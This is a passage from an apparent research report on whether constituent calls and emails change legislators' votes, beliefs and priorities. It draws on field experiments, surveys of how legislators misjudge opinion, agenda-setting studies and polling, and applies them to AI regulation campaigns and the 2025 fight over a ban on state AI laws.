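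| Experiment | Support without the lobbyist's information | Support with it | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College funding, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College funding, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Student aid, 2018 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The veterans experiment is the most informative. Its 95% interval runs from about −5 to +3 points, which rules out an effect as large as the one in Michigan. The two college funding experiments measured only the effect of adding the research report to a request, because every legislator, including those in the control group, got an email asking for a tweet. In the student aid experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted, which gives little evidence of how any of them would have voted.

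Camp and colleagues found a positive effect when the legislature's own employee gave the briefing. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills on which they had this briefing, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But the employee's briefings covered two already popular bills unusually often. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect was 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be due to chance. An experiment with the same employee a year earlier had found an increase of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more plausible. The researchers conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than lobbyists. That is reasonable, but the estimated effects of staff and lobbyist briefings differed by only about 5 points in this experiment, with a standard error of nearly 4.

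These results fit with Bergan's if legislators learn different things from constituents and lobbyists. A lobbyist's report explains what a bill would do, while a constituent's call shows that a voter cares about it. A legislator may distrust the report but take the call seriously. The call would then work by correcting the legislator's view of local opinion. Experiments that give legislators this information directly have had mixed results. Butler and Nickerson's *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?* found that district survey results changed votes in New Mexico, but Kalla's *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (2018) found that most state legislators did not care to learn such results.

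Camp and colleagues give a broader reason to doubt very large effects. Parties, lobbyists, the media and constituents all try to influence the same votes, and they cannot all have large, consistent and independent effects. If three emails reliably changed a legislator's chance of supporting a bill by 20 percentage points, votes would swing back and forth as one group after another discovered this. It is more likely that messages work well on some bills and hardly at all on most.

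Other field experiments show that the setting and the messenger matter. Christian Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislators' staff over dinner raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, while lobbying them in the capitol building did not work. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, describing the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Porter Magee reports that senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when the attendees were described as donors. The experiment measured access to meetings rather than votes, but it suggests that ordinary constituents often speak to more junior staff.

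### When a few votes change the result

Suppose 20 legislators are undecided about an AI bill, and calls from constituents make each of them 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes. On average, the calls add 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 yes votes. They change the result only if the bill would otherwise have fallen short by about that many votes.

If each of the 20 undecided legislators starts with a 50% chance of voting yes and decides independently, the bill's chance of passing depends heavily on how many of their votes it needs. If it needs 12, the calls raise its chance of passing from 25% to 67%. If it needs 17, they raise it only from about 0.1% to 2%. If it needs only 5, it will almost certainly pass with or without the calls.

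The result also depends on the size of the effect. If calls on a well-known AI bill make each of 20 legislators only 3 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the bill gains an average of 0.6 votes. Its chance of getting at least 12 votes then rises from 25% to 35%, which may still be worth the effort of a few hundred callers.

The 12-point effect in the Michigan experiment is an average over all legislators, including those who had already made up their minds, so the effect on undecided legislators may be larger. If only half were open to persuasion, the calls must have moved that half by about 24 points. A campaign that could identify these legislators would waste fewer calls, but campaigns often guess wrong about who is undecided.

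### How many messages it takes to change an outcome

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the two experiments to estimate how many messages it would take, on average, to change the outcome of one vote. The estimate combines three quantities:

- *s*, the number of percentage points by which one message shifts a legislator's vote
- *N*, the number of legislators
- *f*, the chance that a one-point shift in the whole chamber's vote changes the outcome

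The post's formula multiplies *s*, *N* and *f*. But if each message goes to one legislator, the calculation should divide by *N*, because shifting one legislator out of 148 changes the total very little. The chance that one message changes the outcome is then (*s* ÷ *N*) × *f*. The post's results make sense only with division, since multiplying by *N* would make a single phone call almost certain to change the law.

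For *s*, the model conservatively uses smaller effects than Bergan found. For *f*, it uses congressional voting records to estimate how many past outcomes would have changed if the vote had shifted by a given amount. To extend the state estimate to Congress, it scales up the number of messages by population and then doubles it, because Congress attracts more mail and lobbying.

| | Michigan legislature | US Congress |
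|---|---|---|
| Messages per changed outcome (median) | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
| 90% range | 6,200 to 130,000 | 810,000 to 17 million |
| Cost (median) | $440,000 | $58 million |
| 90% range | $31,000 to $3.8 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The median cost for California is $3.1 million. Most of that is the value of volunteers' time, about $26 a message, which assumes that volunteers have above-average incomes and each write a personal letter. But the New Hampshire emails were probably form messages, which take about a tenth of the time, so the model may combine the effect of form messages with the cost of personal letters.

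The bigger problem is the assumption that every message has the same effect. Dividing the 12-point effect in Michigan by 22 calls gives 0.55 points per call. With that value of *s*, the published figure of 17,000 messages implies that *f* is about 1.6%. But Bergan and Cole found no extra benefit from making 33 or 65 calls. If the effect levels off, the cost per outcome depends almost entirely on how many calls it takes to reach that point, and the smallest number tested in Michigan was 22.

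| Calls per legislator needed for the full 12 points | Calls needed to reach all 148 legislators | Calls per changed outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | about 770 |
| 22 | 3,256 | 17,000 |
| 65 | 9,620 | about 50,000 |

In each row, a campaign that reaches all 148 legislators has about a 19% chance of changing the outcome, and further calls do not raise it. A group that made 17,000 calls about a single bill would average about 115 per legislator, well above the most that Bergan and Cole tested, and could not expect its chances to rise to 100%.

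*Writing Your Representatives* acknowledges that the model does not apply to giant campaigns. Its example is 19,000 messages to Congress, which would have a 1% chance of changing an outcome. The 2.2 million figure is therefore best read as an average over many small campaigns on different bills, not as the amount needed to pass a particular bill. It is also the less reliable of the two figures, because it extrapolates from state legislatures to offices that get far more mail.

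An average over past votes can also mislead a group that cares about one bill. Calls could be worth many times the average if the bill is two votes short, but would be worth almost nothing if it has a safe majority. The model covers only bills that reach a vote, and the AI Kill Switch Act has not reached one.

If the effect does level off, twenty people who want a state AI bill to pass would probably achieve more by finding callers in the districts of undecided legislators who have heard from nobody than by all phoning an office that has already had a hundred calls.

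## What legislators believe their voters want

State legislators and congressional staff often misjudge how many people in their districts support a policy, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points. Constituent contact can correct these errors. A member who wrongly thinks the district opposes AI regulation may change position after hearing from people there. But contact probably also causes some of the errors, because people who write to legislators differ from people who don't.

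### Two routes from opinion to votes

Just after the 1958 election, researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed House members, their opponents and nearly 2,000 constituents in 116 districts. *Constituency Influence in Congress* (Miller and Stokes, 1963) used the interviews to compare opinion in each district with what its member thought that opinion was. It also compared district opinion with the member's own views and roll-call votes. The paper reports these comparisons as correlations, where 1 is a perfect match across districts and 0 is no relationship.

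| Correlation of district opinion with the member's… | Perception of it | Own view | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 0.17 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| Foreign involvement | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Civil rights | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

Members had a fair idea of local opinion on civil rights, the most heated of the three subjects, but little idea of it on the other two. The correlations for those two are probably somewhat too low, because the estimates of local opinion came from about 17 interviews per district and were noisy, which weakens correlations.

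Miller and Stokes described two ways a district can control its member's votes. It can elect someone who already shares its views, or a member seeking re-election can follow what he believes the district wants. Calls and emails work mainly in the second way, which depends on the member's beliefs being roughly right. Members' perceptions of their districts explained more than twice as much of the variation in their civil rights votes as their own views did, though their own views mattered more on social welfare.

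Party helps explain the difference. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about social welfare, so members could guess local opinion from how their districts voted. District votes are a less reliable guide to opinion on bipartisan AI bills, so members probably have to rely more on the people who contact them.

In 1958, more than four-fifths of members who had faced an opponent thought their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result. Yet in contested districts, well over half of constituents had read or heard nothing about either candidate. Miller and Stokes pointed out that members mostly dealt with people who wrote letters, came to meetings and took an interest in legislation. These people gave members a flattering picture of how well voters knew them.

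### How large the errors are

A correlation between legislators' guesses and actual public opinion cannot show whether legislators are all wrong in the same direction, because it would still be perfect if every member guessed 20 points too low. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, measured the size of the errors by asking state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with particular policies. They collected 3,765 responses in 2012 and 2014 and compared the guesses with large public surveys that used nearly the same wording for most questions.

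| Policy | Actual support | Average guess | Democrats' error (points) | Republicans' error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage (2014) | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Police questioning of suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |
| Universal healthcare (2012) | 57% | 43% | −7 | −21 |
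| Abolishing all federal welfare programmes (2012) | 9% | 32% | +16 | +30 |

Almost everywhere, politicians in both parties thought their districts were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made larger errors. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician believed opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. Politicians were much better at judging how their district compared with others, since their guesses rose steadily with actual support.

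People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess near 50%, which could explain much of the error on abolishing welfare. It cannot explain why politicians put support for an assault rifle ban at 39% when it was 57%, because their guesses fell on the wrong side of 50%. Most of the errors also barely changed when Broockman and Skovron compared the 2014 guesses with the opinions of confirmed voters only, so politicians were not simply thinking of people who vote.

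Sitting legislators did little better than other candidates, misjudging opinion on background checks by an average of 32 points. Faulty polling is also unlikely to explain the errors. In the few districts where both parties' candidates responded, Republicans generally estimated the same people's opinions to be more conservative than Democrats did, so at least one estimate had to be wrong.

Most respondents had conducted no polls of their own. Those who had conducted more polls were not significantly more accurate, although a typical campaign poll may measure who is winning rather than what voters think about gun sales.

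### What senior staff believe

Members of Congress depend on staff to tell them what the district thinks, and senior staff make similar mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors about five issues. The survey drew 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of only 9.6%. Democratic offices were somewhat overrepresented, but the sample otherwise resembled Congress fairly well.

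Of these staff, 91% underestimated local support for background checks on gun sales and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated that support.

Staff tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. The errors of staff who favoured a policy differed from those of staff who opposed it by 17 to 36 points, depending on the issue. Years of experience in Congress made no difference to accuracy, and a close race did not generally help either. On background checks, staff who expected their member to win by only two points still had estimates of constituent opinion that were off by about 43 points.

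These beliefs matter because staff draw on them when advising legislators. More than 80% of respondents said that constituents' opinions or communications were extremely or very important in shaping their advice. In 18 follow-up interviews, staff said that the tally of messages for and against a bill often influenced the recommendation on how to vote, and that they reviewed the most common subjects at weekly meetings with the member. In Abernathy's survey, by contrast, few offices reported such tallies. The interviewees were more senior than Abernathy's respondents, and may have been describing major bills such as the 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act.

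Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also found that staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups misjudged their districts more. The business groups in the survey mostly took conservative positions, so the study could not separate the effect of hearing from companies from that of hearing from conservatives. It also could not rule out that offices with mistaken beliefs seek out such groups.

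An experiment in the same survey gives better evidence that the sender matters. Staff imagined receiving letters about a bill, and the researchers randomly varied how the writers identified themselves. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staff thought the letters were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. That share fell to 34% for writers who called themselves constituents and 29% for members of a nonprofit citizens' group. More than a third of staff who saw the nonprofit version called the letters "not at all representative".

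Each version went to only 17 to 36 staff, so the exact figures are unreliable, and the gap between ordinary constituents and nonprofit members could easily be chance. The advantage for employees is larger and less likely to be chance. If it holds for AI bills, 20 letters from workers at a local data centre could shape an aide's view of the district more than 20 from members of an AI safety group, although neither group is representative of the district.

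### How a tally of messages can mislead

Suppose 500,000 adults in a district have an opinion on the AI Kill Switch Act, and 70% support it. Opponents feel more strongly and are four times as likely as supporters to write to their legislator.

| | People | Share who write | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 350,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 35 |
| Opponents | 150,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 60 |

Of the 95 messages the office gets, 60 (63%) oppose a bill that 70% of the district supports. If both sides wrote ten times as often, the tally would be 600 to 350, still 63% against, and staff might trust it more. If only supporters doubled their rate, they would lead by 70 to 60. The tally would match district opinion only if supporters became as likely to write as opponents, which would mean 140 messages from supporters to the opponents' 60. A campaign that brought in more than 140 would make the bill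 look more popular than it is.

If a share *p* of the district supports a bill, and supporters and opponents write to their legislator at rates *a* and *b*, the share of messages in favour is *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). This matches the district's actual support only when *a* and *b* are equal.

The people who contact legislators are often not representative of their districts. In a 2008 survey that Broockman and Skovron analysed, 43% of Republicans in districts with a Republican House member said they had contacted their member, compared with 30% of Democrats. Republicans made up half the people in those districts but 62% of those who got in touch. The imbalance was smaller in Democratic members' districts, where Republicans made up 36% of residents and 40% of those who got in touch. This matches the pattern in politicians' misjudgments of their constituents, since Republican politicians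 overestimated conservatism most.

The match is suggestive, but the contact data are about Congress and the guesses came from state politicians. The imbalance also looks too small to explain the largest errors. To make 84% support for background checks look like 48% in the mail, opponents would have to be about 5.7 times as likely as supporters to write. In a later survey, 46% of gun owners in the National Rifle Association said they had contacted an official about gun policy, nearly four times the 12% of people without guns who said so. Repeat callers could make up the difference, but the surveys of contact with Congress did not measure how often each person got in touch.

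The direction of the bias can change. Republicans were not more likely to contact Congress in comparable surveys from 1980 to 1992, and the limited pre-2001 data on politicians' perceptions do not show the same conservative tilt. So these studies cannot show whether today's legislators overestimate or underestimate support for AI regulation, which depends on who has been contacting them about it.

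### Discounting people who disagree

The letter-rating experiments found that officials think less of constituents who disagree with them. Bergan suggests this may be why policymakers tend to believe the public is closer to their own position than polls indicate.

Legislators who discount messages they disagree with can get the same mail and each conclude that most constituents agree with them. Suppose two legislators each get 60 messages for an AI bill and 40 against, and each gives half weight to messages they disagree with. The bill's supporter counts 60 for and 20 against, and concludes that 75% of constituents are in favour. The opponent counts 30 for and 40 against, and concludes that 57% are opposed.

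The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views. A researcher who had surveyed political elites more broadly described a large and persistent false consensus effect among them in an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. The research gave less support to the idea that elites generally overestimate how conservative the public is. For AI, this suggests that legislators who oppose regulation tend to underestimate public support for it, while those who favour it tend to overestimate that support.

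In Bergan's experiment, citing a study made writers seem better informed. But a legislator can accept that a constituent is well informed and still think the constituent's view is unusual in the district. Citing a local poll or the result of a local vote might do more to correct a legislator's picture of local opinion.

Congressional staff ask stakeholders for their opinions as well as recording the messages they receive, according to interviews and a survey in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues. This outreach could bring in views missing from the mail, but it could also repeat the mail's bias if staff ask people they already know. An aide may call a teacher or hospital manager they know to be informed about AI, which a letter-writing campaign would not prompt them to do.

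### Giving legislators the real figures

If legislators vote against their districts because they misjudge local opinion, accurate information should change some votes. Butler and Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008, when the governor called a special summer session on a set of spending proposals. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Legislators who got the results were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. The experiment was too small to show whether these legislators also influenced their colleagues.

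Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had far less success in two later field experiments. They invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at an online dashboard of public opinion in their districts, built from a large national survey. Only 11% opened it, despite repeated efforts to reach them. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought.

Differences between the two studies could explain why their results seem to conflict. In New Mexico, legislators got a few figures about proposals they were about to vote on. The legislators in Kalla and Porter's study had to seek out information on a range of national issues, many of which they had already taken positions on. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a legislator might vote differently after seeing a poll but be unable to recall the percentage later. The New Mexico result may also be partly due to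 chance, since only about 110 legislators serve there.

The New Mexico survey suggests that local opinion data on AI would be most useful in a form such as a district poll on the FRONTIER Act that reached the legislative assistant a week before a committee vote. Most offices would probably ignore a link to a website about public attitudes to AI, which would be more like the dashboard.

### Legislators who know and vote otherwise

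Misperception explains only some of the votes that legislators cast against majority opinion in their districts. Matsusaka's *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* found that legislators' votes in ten states matched majority opinion 66% of the time. Legislators voted with their district 93% of the time when their ideology pointed the same way as the district's opinion on a law, but only 28% of the time when it pointed the opposite way. The gap was about as large when Matsusaka compared the same legislator's votes on different laws.

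The sample probably makes representation look worse than it is, because it includes only laws that opponents had forced onto the ballot by petition. Legislators had voted with their districts 80% of the time on laws that voters upheld, compared with 49% on laws that voters repealed.

Matsusaka also tested whether legislators voted against majority opinion because they misread it. If so, he reasoned, they should do this mainly where opinion was closely divided and hard to read. But even in districts where more than 70% of voters were on one side, legislators whose ideology conflicted with the majority's view voted with the majority only 24% of the time.

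This is good evidence against random errors, but weaker evidence against the kind that Broockman and Skovron found. The politicians they surveyed in 2014 misjudged public opinion most on background checks, the policy with the most lopsided support in the survey. A legislator who hears mostly from one side can badly misjudge even a district that is nearly unanimous.

An Alaska law on wolf hunting is harder to explain as a mistake about what voters wanted. Voters had banned a form of aerial hunting by ballot initiative, and less than four years later, in 2000, the legislature overrode the ban by 14 votes to 5 in the Senate and 27 to 11 in the House. Legislators could look up how their own district had voted on the initiative. Voters then rejected the new law in 29 of the 40 House districts. Legislators in places that voted on data-centre limits in November 2026 have a similarly direct measure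 of local opinion, but the Alaska case suggests that some may disregard it.

Legislators may also be listening to only part of their district. Broockman and Skovron point to other research in which legislators responded more to people with high incomes, their own party's supporters and primary voters. It is unclear how often legislators favor these groups deliberately and how often they mistake them for the whole district. Better information from constituents can help only when legislators are making that mistake.

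Even so, local opinion made a difference in Matsusaka's data. Among legislators ideologically opposed to a law, the estimated chance of a yes vote rose from 20% where 40% of the district supported it to 50% where 60% did. Ideology had a larger effect. In an evenly divided district, the chance was 35% for legislators ideologically opposed to the law and 86% for those ideologically in favour. Evidence of local support is therefore most likely to change the votes of legislators with no strong ideological reason to take a side. There may be more of these legislators than usual on AI bills that divide both parties.

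## How public pressure changes what legislators work on

Members of Congress tend to take up an issue after the public starts discussing it, and they follow their own party's supporters more than anyone else. Public pressure may therefore shape AI policy well before a vote by influencing which issues legislators spend time on, a process called agenda-setting. Most bills die without a vote, so a member who agrees with constituents about AI may never have to act on that view.

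### Signs that an issue is a priority

The way a legislator's office spends its time shows how much an issue matters to the legislator better than a roll-call vote does, since a vote records only which side the legislator took. Cosponsoring a bill takes a few minutes, and a speech or social media post takes little more, but writing a bill can take weeks of drafting and negotiation. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent staff, so assigning one of them to work mainly on AI is a significant commitment. Committee chairs decide what their committees take up, so a member of the minority party can rarely get a hearing alone.

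None of these signs shows which policy a legislator wants. A chair who hopes to block state AI laws may hold more hearings on AI than one who hopes to strengthen them.

Campaigns may find it easier to get legislators' attention than to get laws passed. *Where and How Do Movements Matter?* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2006) compared the US environmental movement's organisations, lobbying and protests from 1961 to 1990 with the number of congressional hearings and new laws on the environment, accounting for public opinion and the political climate. The movement's activity was associated with more hearings but had no direct effect on how many laws passed. More laws passed when the environment was already high on Congress's agenda, so the movement may have helped indirectly. Laws were also more likely when protest and conventional lobbying were both high.

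The movement may have grown partly because Congress was becoming interested, since people are more willing to join a cause that seems to be making progress. Professional staff also did much of its lobbying, so the results do not isolate the effect of constituents.

*Turning Out the Grassroots* examines constituent contact more directly, using 21 interviews with environmental activists, lobbyists and legislative staff in state politics, and observations of hearings and lobby days, when supporters visit legislators together. Emails, letters, calls and lobby days drew attention to environmental bills and turned them into public issues, though email campaigns had even a modest effect only under rare conditions. Many interviewees organise such efforts as professionals or activists, so they may overrate them.

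### Who follows whom

Legislators and the public usually care about the same issues at the same time, which could mean that either one is following the other. Monthly polls are too infrequent to show who moved first. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, used daily tweets instead. They collected 651,116 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, and compared them with tweets from four samples of the public:

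- about 25,000 US users chosen at random, to represent the general public
- 10,000 who followed at least one of five large news outlets, the "attentive public"
- 10,000 Democratic supporters, who followed at least three Democrats in Congress and no Republicans
- 10,000 Republican supporters, chosen the same way

Barberá and colleagues sorted the legislators' tweets into 100 topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to appear together. They removed non-political topics such as Thanksgiving and merged duplicates, which left 46 political issues, including gun violence, student debt and the 2013 government shutdown. They then measured each issue's daily share of each group's tweets.

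Their statistical model predicts a group's attention to an issue from the attention that every group, including the group itself, paid to it on each of the previous seven days. In simplified form, for group *i*, issue *j* and day *t*:

*Z*(*i*, *j*, *t*) = *α*(*j*) + Σ *β*(*i*, *k*, *p*) × *Z*(*k*, *j*, *t* − *p*) + error

*Z* is the log odds of the share of attention, *α* accounts for some issues being more popular than others, and the sum covers every group *k* and each lag *p* from one to seven days. If the *β* values linking supporters' past tweets to legislators' current ones are large, supporters tend to shift their attention first. The model also includes tweets from 36 large media outlets, to avoid attributing changes that followed news coverage to the public.

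The table shows how much more attention members of Congress paid to an issue, in total over 15 days, after a group's attention to it rose by 10 percentage points.

| Group whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress: one-day rise | Democrats: lasting rise | Republicans in Congress: one-day rise | Republicans: lasting rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party's supporters | 3 | 7 | about 3 | about 7 |
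| Other party's supporters | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Attentive public | 2.25 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| General public | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The effects were smaller in the other direction, from legislators to the public. When Republicans in Congress raised their attention to an issue by 10 points for a day, their supporters' attention rose by only about 1.25 points. But legislators talk about politics far more than the public does, so their attention makes large shifts more often. The public's attention to a political issue rarely moves by 10 points.

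When attention to an issue rises 10 points for one day among the 10,000 Democratic supporters, they post about 1,800 more tweets on it. A 3-point response from all the Democrats in Congress amounts to roughly 13 extra tweets over 15 days. Barberá and colleagues consider effects of this size meaningful because getting an issue onto the agenda at all is hard, and a little extra attention can sometimes turn it into a major one.

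Members also responded more to their own supporters on the issues those supporters discussed most. They showed no such pattern with the general public. They did follow the public slightly more in 2014, an election year, than in 2013.

Changes in media attention also predicted later changes in Congress's attention better than the reverse, and media attention followed that of party supporters more closely than that of politicians. Some of the public's influence may therefore reach legislators through the news.

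Barberá and colleagues warn that their method cannot rule out hidden causes. A mass shooting, for example, prompts both citizens and legislators to tweet about guns. Citizens can post within minutes, while a member's press aide may need approval, so the public could appear to lead even if nobody in Congress was paying attention to it. The supporters sampled also came from across the country, so few would have been constituents of any particular member. Tweeting is also among the easiest ways to signal a priority, and a member who posts about an issue has not necessarily assigned anyone to work on it.

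### Does salience change policy?

In a 2003 review of published research, the sociologist Paul Burstein concluded that public opinion substantially affects policy, and that the effect is larger on more salient issues, meaning those that matter more to voters than other issues do. The effect remained strong in studies that also accounted for interest groups and elites. Burstein cautioned that the findings might not apply to all issues.

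Studies of how public opinion affects policy call for some caution because researchers usually start with questions that pollsters have asked. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so these studies miss issues that never got coverage. *Democracy's Denominator* started from the national agenda instead and examined hundreds of issues between 1947 and 2000. It found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to what the government did, and that the relationship was negative on highly salient issues that attracted media attention.

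Research on US states suggests the opposite. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues* describes earlier work by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, who found that state policy often conflicts with majority opinion but is more likely to match it on salient issues. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Congress can give a prominent issue a great deal of attention for years without passing any new policy, as it often has with immigration.

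### The Superfund campaign

In 1985 the Sierra Club campaigned for a bill to renew Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. The political scientists Linda Fowler and Ronald Shaiko wrote in 1987 that the House reversed itself and passed a strong version of the bill after the campaign.

Newspaper reports from the time make the reversal look less dramatic. The strong bill lost in committee, not on the House floor. In June a subcommittee voted 13 to 5 against discussing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985), and in July the full Commerce Committee approved a version without cleanup deadlines. That committee had a powerful chairman, John Dingell, and may not have reflected the views of the whole House.

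The Los Angeles Times' *House Environmentalists Vow to Block Superfund Bill* (1985) reported in July that several lobbyists were already predicting a compromise that environmentalists could accept. If they lost, the strong bill's supporters planned to extend the old law briefly and make toxic waste an issue in the 1986 elections. In December the House passed a tougher bill that required work to begin at 600 sites by 1990. Congress approved the final version in October 1986, weeks before the elections, by 386 votes to 27 in the House and 88 to 8 in the Senate. The Los Angeles Times' *House OKs $9-Billion Superfund, Warns on Veto* reported that the long delay was mainly over how to pay for it.

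The Sierra Club's members may still have made a difference by keeping attention on the issue while Congress argued about taxes. But the campaign, the coming election and the bill's existing popularity all pushed Congress in the same direction, so no one can know what it would have done in 1985 without the phone calls.

### What Americans say about regulating AI

Most Americans have told pollsters for years that they want AI regulated. In August 2023, 52% told YouGov that AI should be "much" more regulated and another 26% said "somewhat" more. In a Fox News poll that April, 35% said it was "very" important for the government to regulate AI and 41% said it was "somewhat" important. The total was about the same as YouGov's, but more than half of it came from people who did not feel strongly.

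In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. They asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", with answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Average support for regulation was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

People tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, so this question probably overstates support somewhat. Lundgren and Tallberg also used a harder test, in which respondents chose between pairs of proposals that differed in their aims and in who would enforce them. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than ones that put innovation first. The United States was among the countries where this preference was strongest.

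Support for regulation did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right. Members of Congress mostly follow their own party's supporters, so voters on both sides could give their members a reason to act on bipartisan bills, provided they care enough to bring it up.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. In an April 2026 poll by The Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos, 51% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026).

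### How much AI matters to voters

None of these questions made people choose between AI and other issues. A voter who strongly agrees that AI needs regulation may still decide how to vote based on rent or abortion. Pollsters can test this by asking people to rank a list of issues, or by asking an open question, such as Gallup's about the country's most important problem. The results can differ greatly from those of questions about each issue separately, because someone who wants AI, hospitals and banks all regulated can say yes to each but will usually name only one top problem.

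For a legislator, the number of people who would change their vote over an issue matters more than the number who agree with them. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, and 78% want stricter AI rules while 22% don't. If 1% of supporters and 5% of opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a member who backs strict rules gains 2,340 votes and loses 3,300. If 2% of supporters would switch, the member gains more votes than they lose (4,680 against 3,300), with opinion on AI still split 78% to 22%.

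Ranking questions can also understate AI's importance. Wlezien notes in *On Policy Responsiveness* that people may care less about government decisions than about their results. A voter who fears losing a job to AI might name jobs as the top issue, and one angry about a nearby data centre might name electricity prices. Both could respond to a candidate who talks about AI, but neither would be counted among the people who named AI.

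In June 2026 NOTUS described how much voters care about AI as one of the biggest open questions of the midterm elections, and Alex Bores's primary in Manhattan as one of the purest tests of it. Bores centred his campaign on AI regulation and lost. But Brad Carson had warned before the vote against reading too much into the result, because voters had other issues to weigh. Carson chairs Public First, the pro-regulation super PAC network that backed Bores. Bores's opponents also attacked his ties to AI money, so a voter worried about the industry could have voted against him for that reason.

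### Why legislators took up AI

Legislators have given AI more attention since 2025. Three states have passed frontier safety laws, and Congress has gone from debating a ban on state laws to considering detailed federal rules and emergency shutdown powers. The number of AI bills will probably jump again in January 2027, but some of that increase will mean little, because some lapsed bills will be reintroduced and Democrats can introduce others that they expect Trump to veto, to show voters where they stand.

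Constituents are only one possible cause of this rise. Another is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which was followed by the AI Kill Switch Act. The act's focus on shutting down a misbehaving model closely fits that incident. But a draft of federal AI rules was already circulating in June, and California and New York had passed their safety laws the year before. The break-in can therefore help explain why Congress turned to shutdown powers, but not why it was already working on AI. Advances in AI capabilities are also a possible cause, but they continued throughout the period, so timing alone can't confirm or rule them out.

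Industry lobbying probably explains much of the attention to preemption, since each new state law gives companies another reason to ask Congress for a single standard. The House's 2025 vote to ban state AI laws is hard to explain as a response to the public, because most Americans wanted more regulation. The Senate's vote to remove the ban fits public opinion better, but state officials also had their own reasons to defend their powers.

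The effect of news coverage is harder to separate from that of constituent contact, because legislators and their constituents see the same stories. If a congressional office gets 50 calls in the week after a story about a rogue AI agent, and the member then asks about AI at a hearing, the calls may have prompted the question, or the story may have prompted both the calls and the question.

The evidence that constituents influence what legislators work on is strongest for data centres, because residents have done more than answer polls. Local opposition had blocked tens of billions of dollars of investment by June 2026, according to NOTUS. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, told NOTUS that he had proposed a public fund that would own part of the AI industry because people across the country were voicing concerns about AI and data centres. But politicians like to say that they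 are responding to the public, and Sanders had criticised large corporations for decades before AI became prominent, so he may have proposed the fund without that pressure.

Neither Bergan nor Camp and colleagues tested whether constituents' calls change what legislators work on. A campaign could test this by randomly choosing which members its supporters call in the first month, then comparing how many members in each group cosponsor a bill or raise AI at a hearing. Supporters could call the remaining members a month later, so the delay would do little harm unless a vote was coming soon.

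## Campaigns asking citizens to contact lawmakers about AI

Since 2025, campaigns in the United States and Britain have helped people send lawmakers hundreds of thousands of messages about AI. Their biggest success came on 1 July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But state officials, advocacy lawyers and a conservative talk show probably influenced that vote more than constituents' emails did.

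Campaigns can fairly easily count the messages they generate. It is harder to tell whether those messages led lawmakers to take a public position, and harder still to tell whether the messages changed a law.

### The fight over a ten-year ban

The R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium (a temporary ban) on state AI laws in 2024. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the idea at a hearing in May 2025. House Republicans then put a ten-year version into the budget bill that they narrowly passed on 22 May. Two weeks later, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she had not known the moratorium was in the 940-page bill and would have voted no if she had.

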